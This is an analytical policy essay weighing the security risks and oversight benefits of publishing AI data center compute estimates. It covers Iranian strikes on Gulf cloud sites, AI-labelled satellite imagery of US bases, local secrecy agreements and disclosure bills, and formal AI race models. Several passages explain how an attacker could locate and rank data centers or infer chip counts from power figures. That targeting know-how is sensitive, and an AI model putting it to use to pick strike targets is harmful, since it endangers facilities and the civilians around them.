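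An attacker looking for the AWS sites would have found an ordinary data center directory more useful than a database of the largest AI data centers. AWS opened its Bahrain region in 2019 and its UAE region in 2022, before the rush to build giant AI campuses. Data Center Map, one such directory, used to show addresses and coordinates for data centers in the region to anyone, but now limits them to paying customers in some countries because of the conflict.

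Outside analysis adds the most information about capacity. From the announced 200 MW, Epoch AI estimates that the first two buildings will hold about 253,000 H100e and cost $7.6 billion. It projects about 2.02 million H100e for the full gigawatt in early 2028, a third more than Colossus 2 has today. In the November 2025 image, its researchers saw that the two buildings were partly built and found no clear sign of others. An Iranian officer who read the entry closely would have learned that the 1 GW campus had no working chips. Destroying it would have taken no AI compute out of service, though it would have frightened investors and cost its owners a great deal of money.

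### What Iran seems to have wanted

RUSI suggests three motives for the March strikes. The first was to harm the Gulf states, which had spent heavily to attract technology companies and present themselves as safe places to invest. Hitting an American company could also hurt the US stock market. The second was to interfere with military computing, or at least to warn companies that support American forces. The third was to disrupt ordinary life, so that people in the Gulf felt the war. Iran could pursue all three without an estimate of compute, as long as it could find a large building that belonged to a well-known American company.

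Public databases don't show whether a data center is used for military work, which is the fact that would matter most to a commander trying to weaken an enemy's forces. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the United States or Israel ran military work at the sites it hit. Cloud companies don't publish lists of their clients or say where they process each client's data, and they can move work from one region to another. The Guard told state media that the attacks were meant to find out what role the facilities played in supporting enemy forces.

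This secrecy also puts civilians at risk. Under the laws of war, a data center that does only civilian work is protected, while one that also serves a military can be a lawful target if the military benefit outweighs the civilian harm. An attacker who cannot tell them apart may suspect every large cloud site of military use. A public register of military use could in principle protect the purely civilian sites, but it would also show attackers which sites serve a military, and it would be out of date as soon as a company moved military work to another site.

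A war over AI itself could be different, because a government trying to reduce a rival's AI capacity would want to know which sites hold the most chips. The hub comes close to providing that ranking for free. The Gulf strikes are a poor guide to how much such a list would help, because Iran had no evident need for one. The UAE's new plan could also make outside analysis more valuable to an attacker, since several smaller sites are harder to find and rank by importance than a single campus of ten square miles is to identify.

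### MizarVision and the images of American bases

A dispute over satellite images of American bases is better evidence of what ready-made analysis adds. MizarVision, a company founded in Hangzhou in 2021, uses AI to find and label military equipment in satellite images. According to IBTimes UK's *Chinese Firms Used AI Satellites to Show Iran Exactly Where US Troops*, the company posted labeled images on social media in late February that showed American fighters in Israel and refueling aircraft in Saudi Arabia. It also tracked two aircraft carriers. The labels made the images useful to people who could not have interpreted them without help, much as Epoch AI's estimates do for pictures of data centers.

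The source of the images matters because Washington has some influence over American satellite companies and much less over Chinese ones. Hu Bo, who directs a Chinese research group that tracks American forces, told the newsletter Pekingnology that he was "100% sure" the images came from American and European satellites. An analyst can estimate where a satellite was from an image's content and the time it was taken, then look for a match among published orbits. Hu also said the level of detail matched that of Western satellites. MizarVision told the South China Morning Post that it used both Western and Chinese suppliers, but would not give the source of particular images.

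Western companies dispute parts of this account. In *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces*, a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, the American company Vantor said it sells no imagery to Chinese entities. Planet Labs, another American company, said it had checked that the images posted during the war did not come from its satellites. The European company Airbus did not comment. The Greek newspaper To Vima described a letter in which the chairman of the US House committee on China cited reports that MizarVision may have used Airbus data as well as Chinese imagery. A mixture of sources seems most likely, possibly with some images bought through resellers.

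The evidence that the posts helped Iran is thinner than some headlines suggest. On April 5 the Australian broadcaster ABC News quoted an unnamed source in the US Defense Intelligence Agency as saying the Pentagon believed the Guard was using the images to help choose targets. Other outlets repeated this with more confidence. For example, Army Recognition's *Iran Uses Chinese AI Satellite Imagery to Target U.S. Military Bases* attributed the claim to "U.S. defense intelligence", although it cited the same ABC report. The Washington Post found American officials and intelligence experts divided on whether such tools were a genuine threat and whether adversaries were using them.

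Washington imposed sanctions on May 8. The US State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says in general terms that the sanctions were partly for satellite imagery that enabled Iranian strikes on American forces, but it accuses each of the three Chinese companies of something different:

- MizarVision "published open-source images detailing U.S. military activity" during the war.
- The Earth Eye provided satellite imagery to Iran.
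- Chang Guang Satellite Technology collected images of American and allied military facilities to support Iranian requests.

The State Department did not claim in its entry on MizarVision that the company dealt with Iran or that Iran used its posts. But it sanctioned both MizarVision and The Earth Eye under a clause that covers services or assistance to Iran related to the use of arms. The US government was thus willing to treat open publication as help to an enemy, at least when the publisher was Chinese and the subject was American forces in wartime. MizarVision used the sanctions notice in a recruitment advertisement, according to IBTimes UK. China's foreign ministry criticized the sanctions as unilateral and without a basis in international law.

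If the State Department's other two accusations are right, Iran could easily have replaced MizarVision's posts, because one Chinese company was supplying it with images directly and another was taking pictures at Iran's request. Kasapoglu, an analyst at the Hudson Institute think tank in Washington, writes that the Guard reportedly established ties with Chang Guang and a second Chinese satellite company in 2024. The Washington Post has also reported that Russia gave Iran information for targeting American forces.

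Iran also had its own analysts. The US State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of August 24 accuses Dadenegar, an Iranian company, of helping the military target American and partner facilities and assess the damage. Dadenegar used commercial Chinese satellite images for some of this work.

Iran's accuracy doesn't show which of these sources mattered, because images from any of the suppliers, or from several together, could have contributed to it. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found damage to 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites, and one expert who reviewed it saw no craters from misses.

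The parallel with compute data is limited because data centers don't move. A labeled image of a base can lose its value within days as aircraft and ships move, while an old database entry can still give the right location for a data center. But a government also has months or years to find a data center by itself, so a public map of data centers should save an attacker less than a fresh map of aircraft would.

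### Which governments gain most from ready-made analysis

Governments with strong satellite services gain the least from a free map of data centers. China and Russia can photograph a construction site whenever they choose and have analysts to study the pictures, so they would mainly use the map to check their own work.

Iran is much weaker in space. *The Iranian use of space operations during Epic Fury*, in The Space Review, reports that Iran has a single high-resolution imaging satellite, the Russian-built Khayyam, which can show details about 0.7 meters across. That is more than enough to find a large campus but probably too coarse to count cooling fans. With only its own satellite, Iran would therefore have gained more from an estimate of a site's compute than from the site's location.

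Iran could make up for much of this weakness through its Chinese suppliers and its Russian partner. Planet Labs restricted its images of the Middle East after a request from Washington, but the request did not bind Chinese companies. Even armed groups can find suppliers. The State Department says Chang Guang provided images to the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, for attacks on American forces.

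The governments that stand to gain most from public data on AI compute have weapons that can reach a data center but no good satellites, no partner willing to share images, and few analysts who can interpret them. Commercial images can make up for part of the missing satellite coverage, but analysts are harder to replace, so a finished estimate of which sites matter would help these governments more than additional images.

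## What voters, legislators and regulators gain from publication

So far, democratic oversight of data centers has relied more on ordinary public records, such as deeds, permits and contracts, than on compute estimates. Most residents and local officials want to know who is building near them, how much power and water the site will use and what it will cost the public. Compute estimates help answer a narrower set of questions, mainly how much AI capacity a few companies hold and whether their announcements are true.

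### Residents and ratepayers

In Anthony Township, in rural Pennsylvania, the energy company Talen would meet the supervisors only if they signed a secrecy agreement. One supervisor, Craig High, refused, and learned months later that Talen was planning a data center. Huangpu (2026) reports in *Data center developers are pushing Pa. government officials to sign secrecy agreements* that residents fought the plan and that county officials have repeatedly voted against rezoning the land.

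Publishing a project's records lets residents check its terms, even if it doesn't stop the project. In West Feliciana Parish, Louisiana, officials put the file for a $10 billion data center on the parish website, including the water and power agreements, the land appraisals and the signed contract, so residents can look up which tax breaks the company got. According to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026), construction is going ahead and residents still worry about water, noise and tax breaks.

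Compute databases usually come too late for decisions like these. Satellite images show nothing until someone clears the land, and by then officials have normally approved the project. A database is more useful once a site is growing. For example, according to Epoch AI's notes on the Colossus 2 site in Memphis, quoted by 404 Media, the owner put gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster. People living near the turbines could learn from the notes which data center the turbines served, though 404 Media doesn't mention anyone who did.

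Electricity customers worry about paying for power lines and plants that a data center needs. Florida's 2026 data center law, SB 484, requires utilities to charge the full cost of service to any customer with an expected peak demand of 50 MW or more. A utility can apply this rule without a public database because these customers have to tell the utility how much power they want. Unless someone publishes that figure, other customers don't see it and have to trust the utility and its regulator.

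A public list of construction sites might help utilities judge which requests for power are serious. Developers shop around for the best deal, so a utility may receive a request from a project that is built elsewhere. This benefit is plausible but hypothetical.

Pennsylvania now requires data centers that use more than 10 MW to disclose their energy and water use annually, under a rule the legislature passed with the state budget in July 2026. *Lawmakers up transparency for data centers, leave $2B tax exemption untouched* (Huangpu, 2026) reports that environmental groups considered the rule positive but not especially meaningful. The groups wanted rules on who pays for new power lines and where the electricity comes from. Disclosure can show residents that they have a problem, but they need other laws to address it.

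### Legislators, journalists and investors

Many legislators are still collecting basic facts. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, counted 47 data center measures that American states had adopted in their 2026 sessions by the end of July. Twelve ordered data collection or a study. Florida's law, for instance, commissions an independent study, due in July 2027, of the economic, environmental and health effects of large data centers.

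Published compute estimates could give legislators some independent figures sooner, but state legislators have shown little interest in compute. Bernard found that their bills treat data centers as physical installations, regardless of what the computers inside are used for. Members of Congress pay more attention to AI itself, which at least 13 of their 43 data center bills mention in the title. The Council on Foreign Relations used compute data to argue against selling H200 chips to China, although this doesn't show that the data changed a decision.

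The best-documented use is checking companies' claims, as the Federation of American Scientists did when it found that Khazna had overstated its progress in Ajman. Local journalists can also use the published data without training in reading images. 404 Media took its figures for Meta's site in New Albany, Ohio, directly from Epoch AI's map: $18 billion spent so far and 691 MW of power.

Investors have a similar need, because a company's accounts may not show everything it is building. AI Now Institute's *Public Disclosure Laws*, a set of proposals from a research group critical of the AI industry, warns that technology companies finance some data centers through separate legal entities, which keeps the debt off the companies' balance sheets. Investors can use an outside estimate of a site's cost to spot spending that the accounts leave out, but the estimate can't show who owes the money.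 Free data mainly helps small investors and the reporters they read, since large investors can buy their own. It is hard to point to a case where free data led a company to correct its accounts.

Citizens who want to know how much AI compute a few companies control depend almost entirely on outside estimates. Pilz and colleagues found, for example, that companies now own most of the compute. Nobody could learn this from power bills or zoning files, and it affects whether governments can still do leading AI research without those companies. But the benefit to democracy is mostly asserted. Epoch AI's Jean-Stanislas Denain told 404 Media that it seemed "very good" for such a resource to exist, which is reasonable, but he didn't describe a law or a vote that it had influenced.

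### Nondisclosure agreements

Data center developers often ask local officials to sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep certain information secret, before they will discuss a project. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, and a research partner found NDAs in at least 25 of the 31 cases they surveyed in Virginia. (Michigan Public calls the cases projects, while AI Now Institute's *NDAs* calls them localities.) In Wisconsin, developers used them for four of seven major projects, and some officials knew of the plans more than a year before the public did, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Lawmakers Move To Ban Data Center Gag Orders On Local Officials* (2026).

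Louisiana has some of the most extensive secrecy that reporters have uncovered. Records requests there turned up at least 54 NDAs that elected officials had signed since early 2024, on projects of all kinds. Governor Jeff Landry signed one with Meta's data center subsidiary, as Type Investigations' *Gag order* (2026) reports. Type Investigations' *A muzzle on elected officials* (2026) describes a resident who asked her mayor and several state legislators about a local project and got no answer, because all of them had signed NDAs. She learned that it was a $12 billion Amazon data center when Landry announced it in February.

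In Rapides Parish, in central Louisiana, the developer Applied Digital signed nondisclosure agreements with at least five state senators, the parish assessor and every member of the board that negotiated the deal. The board approved the $3.6 billion project with little discussion at a public meeting in April, and the state announced it in May. At a town hall in June, residents booed when officials and company representatives said they would not release the study that found the project's environmental impact negligible.

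An NDA doesn't necessarily override public records law. In Schuylkill County, Pennsylvania, the county's lawyer told a developer that anyone could request the documents anyway, so the agreement would be unenforceable. Larry Padora, who chairs the county commissioners, signed the NDA on that advice. He told Huangpu that the only secret he learned was that Amazon would use the site, and that everyone knew this once the county recorded the deed.

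An NDA often mainly delays disclosure, but the delay covers the months when residents could most easily change the outcome. High argues that by the time people find out, a project has too much momentum for them to stop it. The agreements can also make officials overcautious, because many don't define what is confidential. One between Amazon and Pennsylvania's economic development secretary covers anything that "reasonably should be considered as confidential."

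Compute researchers also have to wait for disclosures, because they rely on permits and other public records. If officials disclose less information or release it later, public databases become less complete and less current. Satellite images can show a building but not its owner, water contract or tax break.

### Why companies want secrecy

Companies and officials who defend NDAs give commercial reasons. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told Huangpu that land prices can change if others learn that a company is looking at a site, and that competitors would gain insight into its business plan. Louisiana's economic development secretary, Susan Bourgeois, says companies would not share information with her agency without NDAs. Wes Cummins, the head of Applied Digital, mainly cites securities law. Applied Digital is publicly traded, so an official who bought shares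 while knowing of an unannounced project could be guilty of insider trading, perhaps without realizing it.

These concerns are real but don't justify all of the secrecy. A buyer has good reason to hide its interest in land until the sale, but much less reason to hide its tax breaks from the people who will pay for them. Cummins's argument supports warning officials and keeping a project confidential for a short time before it is announced. West Feliciana Parish president Kenny Havard accepts NDAs for proprietary information but not for land sales or tax incentives, and his parish got a data center without one. Microsoft has pledged to stop using NDAs with local governments. Cummins would also like to move away from NDAs because they feel "sneaky to people".

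None of these defenders argued that a rival state might read the records, so the secrecy was not designed to address that risk, even if the risk is real. An NDA that expires when the company issues a press release mainly keeps information from competitors, landowners and residents. It does not hide a finished data center from a foreign government.

### The state bills of 2026

Florida's legislature considered two linked bills. An early version of SB 484 would have banned agencies from signing NDAs about data centers and fined them up to $1,000 for violations. The other bill, the Florida Senate's *CS for SB 1118* (2026), would have let a developer ask a county or city to keep its plans out of the public record for 12 months. Officials would have had to disclose that the project was a data center, but not who was behind it. The bill's official justification was that disclosure would help competitors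 and drive investment to other states. The bill also protected a company's security measures, but its justification didn't mention any threat from abroad.

SB 1118 passed three committees but died on March 13 without a vote of the full Senate (Florida Senate, *CS/SB 1118*, 2026). SB 484 became law, but without the ban on NDAs. *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers* (Sexton, 2026) cites a Florida Politics report that the state House rewrote the bill after talks with the White House. Under the enacted law, a company can still ask an economic development agency to keep its plans confidential for 12 months, but data centers can no longer get the second year available to other businesses. This is a small gain for openness, and Governor Ron DeSantis had wanted much more transparency.

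The other main bills would reduce secrecy:

- **Pennsylvania.** The state House voted 171–31 for HB 2359, a bill against data center NDAs. PANO's *State Advocacy*, a page for the state's nonprofits, describes it as a ban on local officials signing them, while Huangpu says it would deny a tax exemption to developers that use them. A Senate committee unanimously approved SB 1408, a ban covering state agencies and local governments, but neither bill had become law by mid-October. Governor Josh Shapiro has banned the agreements in agencies he oversees.
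- **South Dakota.** The South Dakota Legislature's *House Bill 1246* (2026) would have banned confidentiality clauses in any agreement between a public body and a private party about building or locating a data center, and made the agreements public records. It passed a House committee 9–3 in February but did not become law. Applied Digital testified against it.
- **Kentucky.** The Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to data centers* (2026) listed what the public must be able to see once officials approve a project, including the owner or operator, the location, the subsidies and the expected power and water use. Trade secrets, cybersecurity systems and internal designs could stay confidential. It did not pass either.

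Opponents say a ban takes a choice away from local government. In the Pennsylvania debate, Representative Josh Kail pointed out that nobody forces an official to sign, according to WITF's *Pa. legislature wrestles with how to handle data center developments* (2026). That is true, but High's experience suggests that an official who refuses may learn nothing until much later. An individual official has little bargaining power when the company can approach the next county. A statewide ban would remove that pressure within the state.

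Lawmakers in more than a dozen states had introduced such a measure by August, but only Delaware's legislature had passed one, according to *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (Miller, 2026). The Delaware bill bans NDAs that hide information about data centers able to use 100 MW or more. North Dakota's lawmakers rejected a broader ban on NDAs for industrial projects in September, and the New Jersey Senate passed a ban on data center NDAs in October.

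Even a complete ban on NDAs would not always reveal who will use the chips, because the developer may not have chosen a tenant yet. In Limerick Township, Pennsylvania, the lawyer for a proposed data center told supervisors that several companies were interested and that the developer would choose one after getting zoning approval. The AI Now Institute wants developers to name all the companies involved, including the end users. Residents have a fair claim to know who will use a data center near them, but the user's name is also one of the facts most helpful to a spy choosing a target.

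### Reporting to government, and reporting to everyone

In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed to collect compute data for itself. Its *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* would have covered developers of very large AI models and owners of large computing clusters. According to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), they would have had to report every quarter on clusters capable of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second and on their plans for the next six months.

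The department justified the rule on national security grounds, relying mainly on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over industry. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule, and the proposal appears to have lapsed. It would have given officials chip data directly from companies, but the public would still have relied on outside estimates.

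The European Union (EU) collects data from companies, though more about energy than AI. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires anyone who runs a data center with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report on it each year. The reports include the owner, the municipality, the IT power and the energy use, but not the number or type of chips. The Commission can see all the reports and each member state can see those from its own territory, but the public can see only totals for each country and for the EU.

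This secrecy is now disputed. The EU law behind the regulation tells member states to make operators publish certain facts about their data centers, with an exception for trade and business secrets. The Commission's regulation in effect extends that exception to the whole database by treating all information about individual sites as commercially confidential.

Industry lobbyists proposed the confidentiality clause. DIGITALEUROPE, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, asked for confidentiality on commercial grounds in January 2024. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, found that Microsoft and DIGITALEUROPE had secured the clause, and AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* shows that the Commission adopted their wording almost exactly. Ten legal experts said the clause probably violates the Aarhus Convention, which gives the public a right to environmental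 information.

Investigate Europe's *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* reports that members of the European Parliament cited the experts in May 2026 when they asked the Commission to remove the clause. The legislators acted within weeks on what reporters had found in official documents, but the clause is still in force.

The Netherlands passed its own law to publish the reports and has posted all of those from 2024, according to Uptime Institute (2025), a company that certifies data centers. Uptime cited this as a flaw in the EU's promise of confidentiality. Comparing Dutch sites with those in neighboring countries could show whether operators lose business when their reports are published, which would be better evidence than either side has offered.

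In the United States, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has proposed a system closer to the Dutch one. His *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, which has not become law, would require every data center with a power demand of 25 MW or more to report annually on its electricity, water, emissions and backup power. Two federal agencies would publish the reports for each site. NDAs could not block the reports, and an operator that knowingly failed to report could pay up to $100,000 a day.

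Warner's bill also treats national security separately from commercial secrecy. Data centers that work only for the federal government would be exempt from the ordinary rules. Officials would instead collect similar information about them and give it to committees of Congress. The White House budget office would decide what to publish after consulting the intelligence agencies. Voters' representatives would therefore have some way of learning about the government's own computing capacity, even though voters themselves might learn little.

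### Does oversight need chip counts?

For most local questions, the case for publishing power and water figures does not extend to chip counts. Kentucky's bill, Warner's annual reports and AI Now Institute's long list of what the public should know all leave them out. A neighbor who knows how much water a building uses learns nothing more about the local water supply from the number of H100s inside.

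| Question | Facts that answer it | Who needs them |
|---|---|---|
| Will bills rise or water run short? | Peak power, water use, who pays for upgrades | Residents, utilities |
| Is the subsidy worth it? | Owner, tax breaks, permanent jobs | Local voters, legislators |
| Is construction on schedule? | Dated images, capacity in service | Journalists, investors |
| How much AI compute does one company control? | Company totals in H100e, including rented chips | Voters, legislators |
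| Does a rule for large AI clusters apply? | Number and type of chips, network speed | Regulators |

The last two questions are about AI, and power figures can't fully answer them. Take the threshold in the Commerce Department's proposal. If companies measured it in the 8-bit arithmetic used for H100e, it would equal:

10<sup>20</sup> ÷ 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> ≈ 50,500 H100e

A site full of Nvidia's GB200 chips, at about 1,207 H100e per megawatt, would reach the threshold with 42 MW of IT power. A site with the same ratio as Huawei's in Inner Mongolia, about 476 H100e per megawatt, would need 106 MW. A regulator who knew only that a site used 70 MW couldn't tell whether the rule applied.

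Warner's own bill has the same problem. It would take a tax break away from AI data centers, which it defines as those with at least one graphics processor (the type of chip Nvidia makes) and at least 20% of their capacity devoted to AI. To apply that definition, the tax authority would need to know which chips a data center has and how much of its capacity is used for AI. The power and water reports the bill requires would not provide this information.

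Regulators could enforce a threshold or a tax rule using chip counts that they collect but don't publish. Unpublished counts would work less well for judging how much power a few companies have, because a government may want to protect those companies or may depend on them for its own computing. Both uses also require a government to collect the data. With the Commerce Department's proposal gone, American voters and most of their legislators have no source except outside estimates.

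Publishing power figures while withholding chip counts would also hide less than it seems to. An analyst could roughly estimate a site's IT power by dividing the peak electricity demand in one of Warner's reports by the site's power usage effectiveness. The analyst would still have to work out the type of chip, but would no longer have to estimate power by counting cooling fans. A government that publishes accurate power figures to inform residents will therefore also help foreign analysts estimate compute.

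Company totals would be enough for voters who want to know how much AI compute each company controls, but outside researchers need site figures, such as the number of chips in each building, to check those totals. A company could instead publish its own total and let an independent auditor compare it with the site records, but the public would then have to trust the auditor.

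## Whether knowing a rival's compute makes an AI race safer

If governments in an AI race learn from published compute data how strong their rivals are, they might relax, or they might start taking risks that endanger everyone. In formal models, the outcome depends mainly on how close the rivals are and how much luck affects who wins.

### A race in which knowledge adds danger

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is:

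Score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own safe AI at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. Cutting corners on safety often changes who wins when µ is small but rarely does when µ is large, because the teams' capabilities then usually differ by too much.

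Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions: teams know nobody's capability, not even their own; they know only their own; or they know everyone's. For each, they look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own choice. Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and µ = 2.

If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose the same safety level and each has an even chance of winning. A team that gives up a small amount of safety, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/2. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/2. At full safety the gain and the loss are equal, so neither team gives up any safety and the risk of disaster is zero.

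If each team knows only its own capability, its best choice is to set its safety level at half its capability (s = c/2). A weak team takes large risks because it would probably lose otherwise. The stronger team still wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3, and the risk of disaster is 1/3.

If both teams know both capabilities, the leader sets its safety according to the gap between them. Suppose the leader's capability is 1.5 and the laggard's is 1.2. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, its score would be 1.0, and the laggard would beat that with a safety of just under 0.2, since it prefers a 20% chance of a safe AI to certain defeat. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety to 0.3, the size of the gap, because the laggard would then have to abandon all its precautions to catch up. That leaves a 70% risk of disaster. A leader who knew only its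 own capability would have chosen a safety of 0.75, for a risk of 25%.

Knowing a rival's capability can also make the race safer. If the laggard's capability were only 0.4, a leader who knew this could take every precaution and still win, while one who didn't would again accept a 25% risk. But over all possible pairs, this knowledge adds more risk in close races than it removes in distant ones, and the average risk with it is 5/12, or about 42%.

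The formulas give these results for two teams:

| Enmity | Maximum capability (µ) | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if each knows itself | Risk if all know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the last row, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues note that this can happen when rivals are less hostile and cutting corners matters a lot. Knowing nothing is safest in every row, but a government can count its own chips, so for compute the choice is between private and public knowledge.

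### How luck changes the result

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of this model but drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their version, for two states:

Chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead in score))

Here exp is the exponential function and m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when m is 6, and more than 99% when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

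In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above about 6, and safer when m is below it. A lower m gives luck a larger role in deciding the winner, which makes close races less dangerous. Two evenly matched states will drop their precautions if a tiny lead guarantees victory, but if the same lead only improves the odds a little, it is often not worth the added danger. Luck does less to reduce the danger of secrecy, which is that weak states cut corners without knowing how far behind they are, and one of them may win.

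Whether published compute data makes the AI race safer therefore depends partly on how decisive that race is. Nobody can measure this directly, but Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging it by how sure governments are that effort will bring success. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing their results on nuclear fission. As the uncertainty shrank, the United States spent far more and accepted greater risks. In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues warned against AI hype and cited experts who thought human-level systems were decades away. AI has since advanced much faster than those experts expected, so the high-decisiveness case, in which public knowledge is the more dangerous, now deserves more weight.

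The size of the gap matters too. The United States has far more AI compute than China, and in both models a wide, publicly known gap should calm the race. In a different model, from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the effect depends on how hostile the rivals are. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a moderately hostile laggard will not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, but Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in the same model a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high. A very hostile government might take more chances if it saw proof that it was far behind.

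The leading American AI companies are probably much closer to one another than the United States is to China, so a race to the bottom seems more likely among them. But free data adds little to that danger, because these companies can buy detailed estimates of each other's sites.

Both race models also leave out the most obvious response to compute data, which is to buy more chips. They fix each side's capability at the start and let each side change only its level of safety. They can therefore help explain when competitors will cut corners on safety, but not whether publishing a compute figure will make a rival buy chips faster.

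### Worst-case estimates

The main argument for publication is that governments tend to assume the worst when they don't know a rival's capabilities. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959. In 1961 the United States, which had 40 such missiles, learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly sharing its real capabilities. They also cite Albert Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

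The missile case is weaker evidence than it seems that better information makes a race safer. The United States had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1965, four years after it learned that the Soviet Union had far fewer than it had feared. By the time a better estimate arrives, a government may already have funded the factories and have other reasons to keep building.

Secrecy can also lead to estimates that are too low. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, quotes General Anthony Cotton, then the commander of American nuclear forces, as saying in 2025 that China had outpaced every previous American estimate. Accurate public data may alarm people when it corrects an underestimate. The US government had underestimated Soviet progress on satellites before Sputnik launched in October 1957. Afterwards it revived its own delayed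 program and put a satellite in orbit within four months.

### The Chinese missile silos

In 2021, American researchers used commercial satellite images to show that China was building far more missile silos than the public knew. Müller (2023) describes the discovery in *Satellites and the Changing Politics of Transparency in World Politics*. The Trump administration had claimed in 2020 that China would at least double its nuclear arsenal. Jeffrey Lewis, of the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, heard a rumor in Washington that China was adding many intercontinental missiles and asked a colleague, Decker Eveleth, to check it.

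The Washington Post reported on June 30 that Eveleth had found a field of missile silos under construction near Yumen, in western China. The Federation of American Scientists then searched for similar sites and announced a second field, near Hami, in late July. The Federation's *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field* described construction spread over about 800 square kilometers. An analyst at the US Air Force's Air University found a third field, in Inner Mongolia, in August. Kristensen and Korda (2021), of the Federation, counted 120 silos near Yumen and expected about 110 near Hami.

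Images of silos don't show how many warheads China will have. The Federation's July analysis, which CounterVortex's *China* reprinted in shortened form, started from about 185 warheads on Chinese intercontinental missiles and gave two possible totals for when the first two fields were complete:

With one warhead per missile: 185 + 230 × 1 = 415

With three warheads per missile: 185 + 230 × 3 = 875

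The researchers could count the holes but had to guess what would go into them. Similarly, analysts of data centers measure a building's power and infer the chips inside.

Some people suggested at the time that the structures were for wind turbines, but later evidence supported the researchers. The three fields have room for up to 320 launchers, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and a Pentagon report of December 2025 concluded that China had probably loaded more than 100 of the silos. Up to two-thirds could still be empty. Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025) notes that the same report put China's whole stockpile in the low 600s through 2024, with production slowing, but still projected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. China was clearly expanding its arsenal, but the high estimate of 2021 had not come true by 2024.

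The silo discoveries seem to have done more to justify the American build-up than to restrain either side. Lewis and the Federation's researchers favored arms control and suggested that China might be worried about whether its smaller force could survive an attack. Supporters of a stronger American arsenal used the same images as proof that the United States had to keep up. The commander of American nuclear forces told Congress in 2022 that the discoveries vindicated earlier warnings. That October the American government included the expected Chinese expansion in its nuclear strategy. China kept building and would not confirm that the silos existed.

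The US government probably learned little from the images, since it had been warning about a Chinese expansion for a year and has its own spy satellites. But they gave it evidence it could show to voters and allies without revealing what those satellites can detect. The race models leave out this effect because, in them, information matters only by changing what each side knows. A government that already has a good estimate of its rival's compute could likewise use a nonprofit's published figure to argue for more spending, whatever conclusion the nonprofit intended.

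### Revealing enough, but not too much

Rivals who want to avoid a race can agree on limits, but then each has to check that the other is complying. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that most attempts fail at this step. Monitoring has to be good enough to catch cheating without revealing so much about a state's other forces that the monitoring side would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement.

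In their model, one requirement sets a minimum chance that monitoring will detect a violation, and the other sets a maximum. Suppose one side will sign only if it has at least a 60% chance of catching the other cheating, but the other can safely accept at most a 40% chance because more thorough inspections would expose its bases to attack. No agreement is then possible. If inspections revealed only whether a side was complying, the two sides could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

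The tradeoff between verifying an agreement and exposing military secrets disappears when a state can check compliance from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build in places where spies could see them. They failed to agree on aircraft and armies, because checking those limits required inspections. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material were. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a freeze of nuclear missiles, but they signed a similar agreement in 1972, after satellites could count missile silos.

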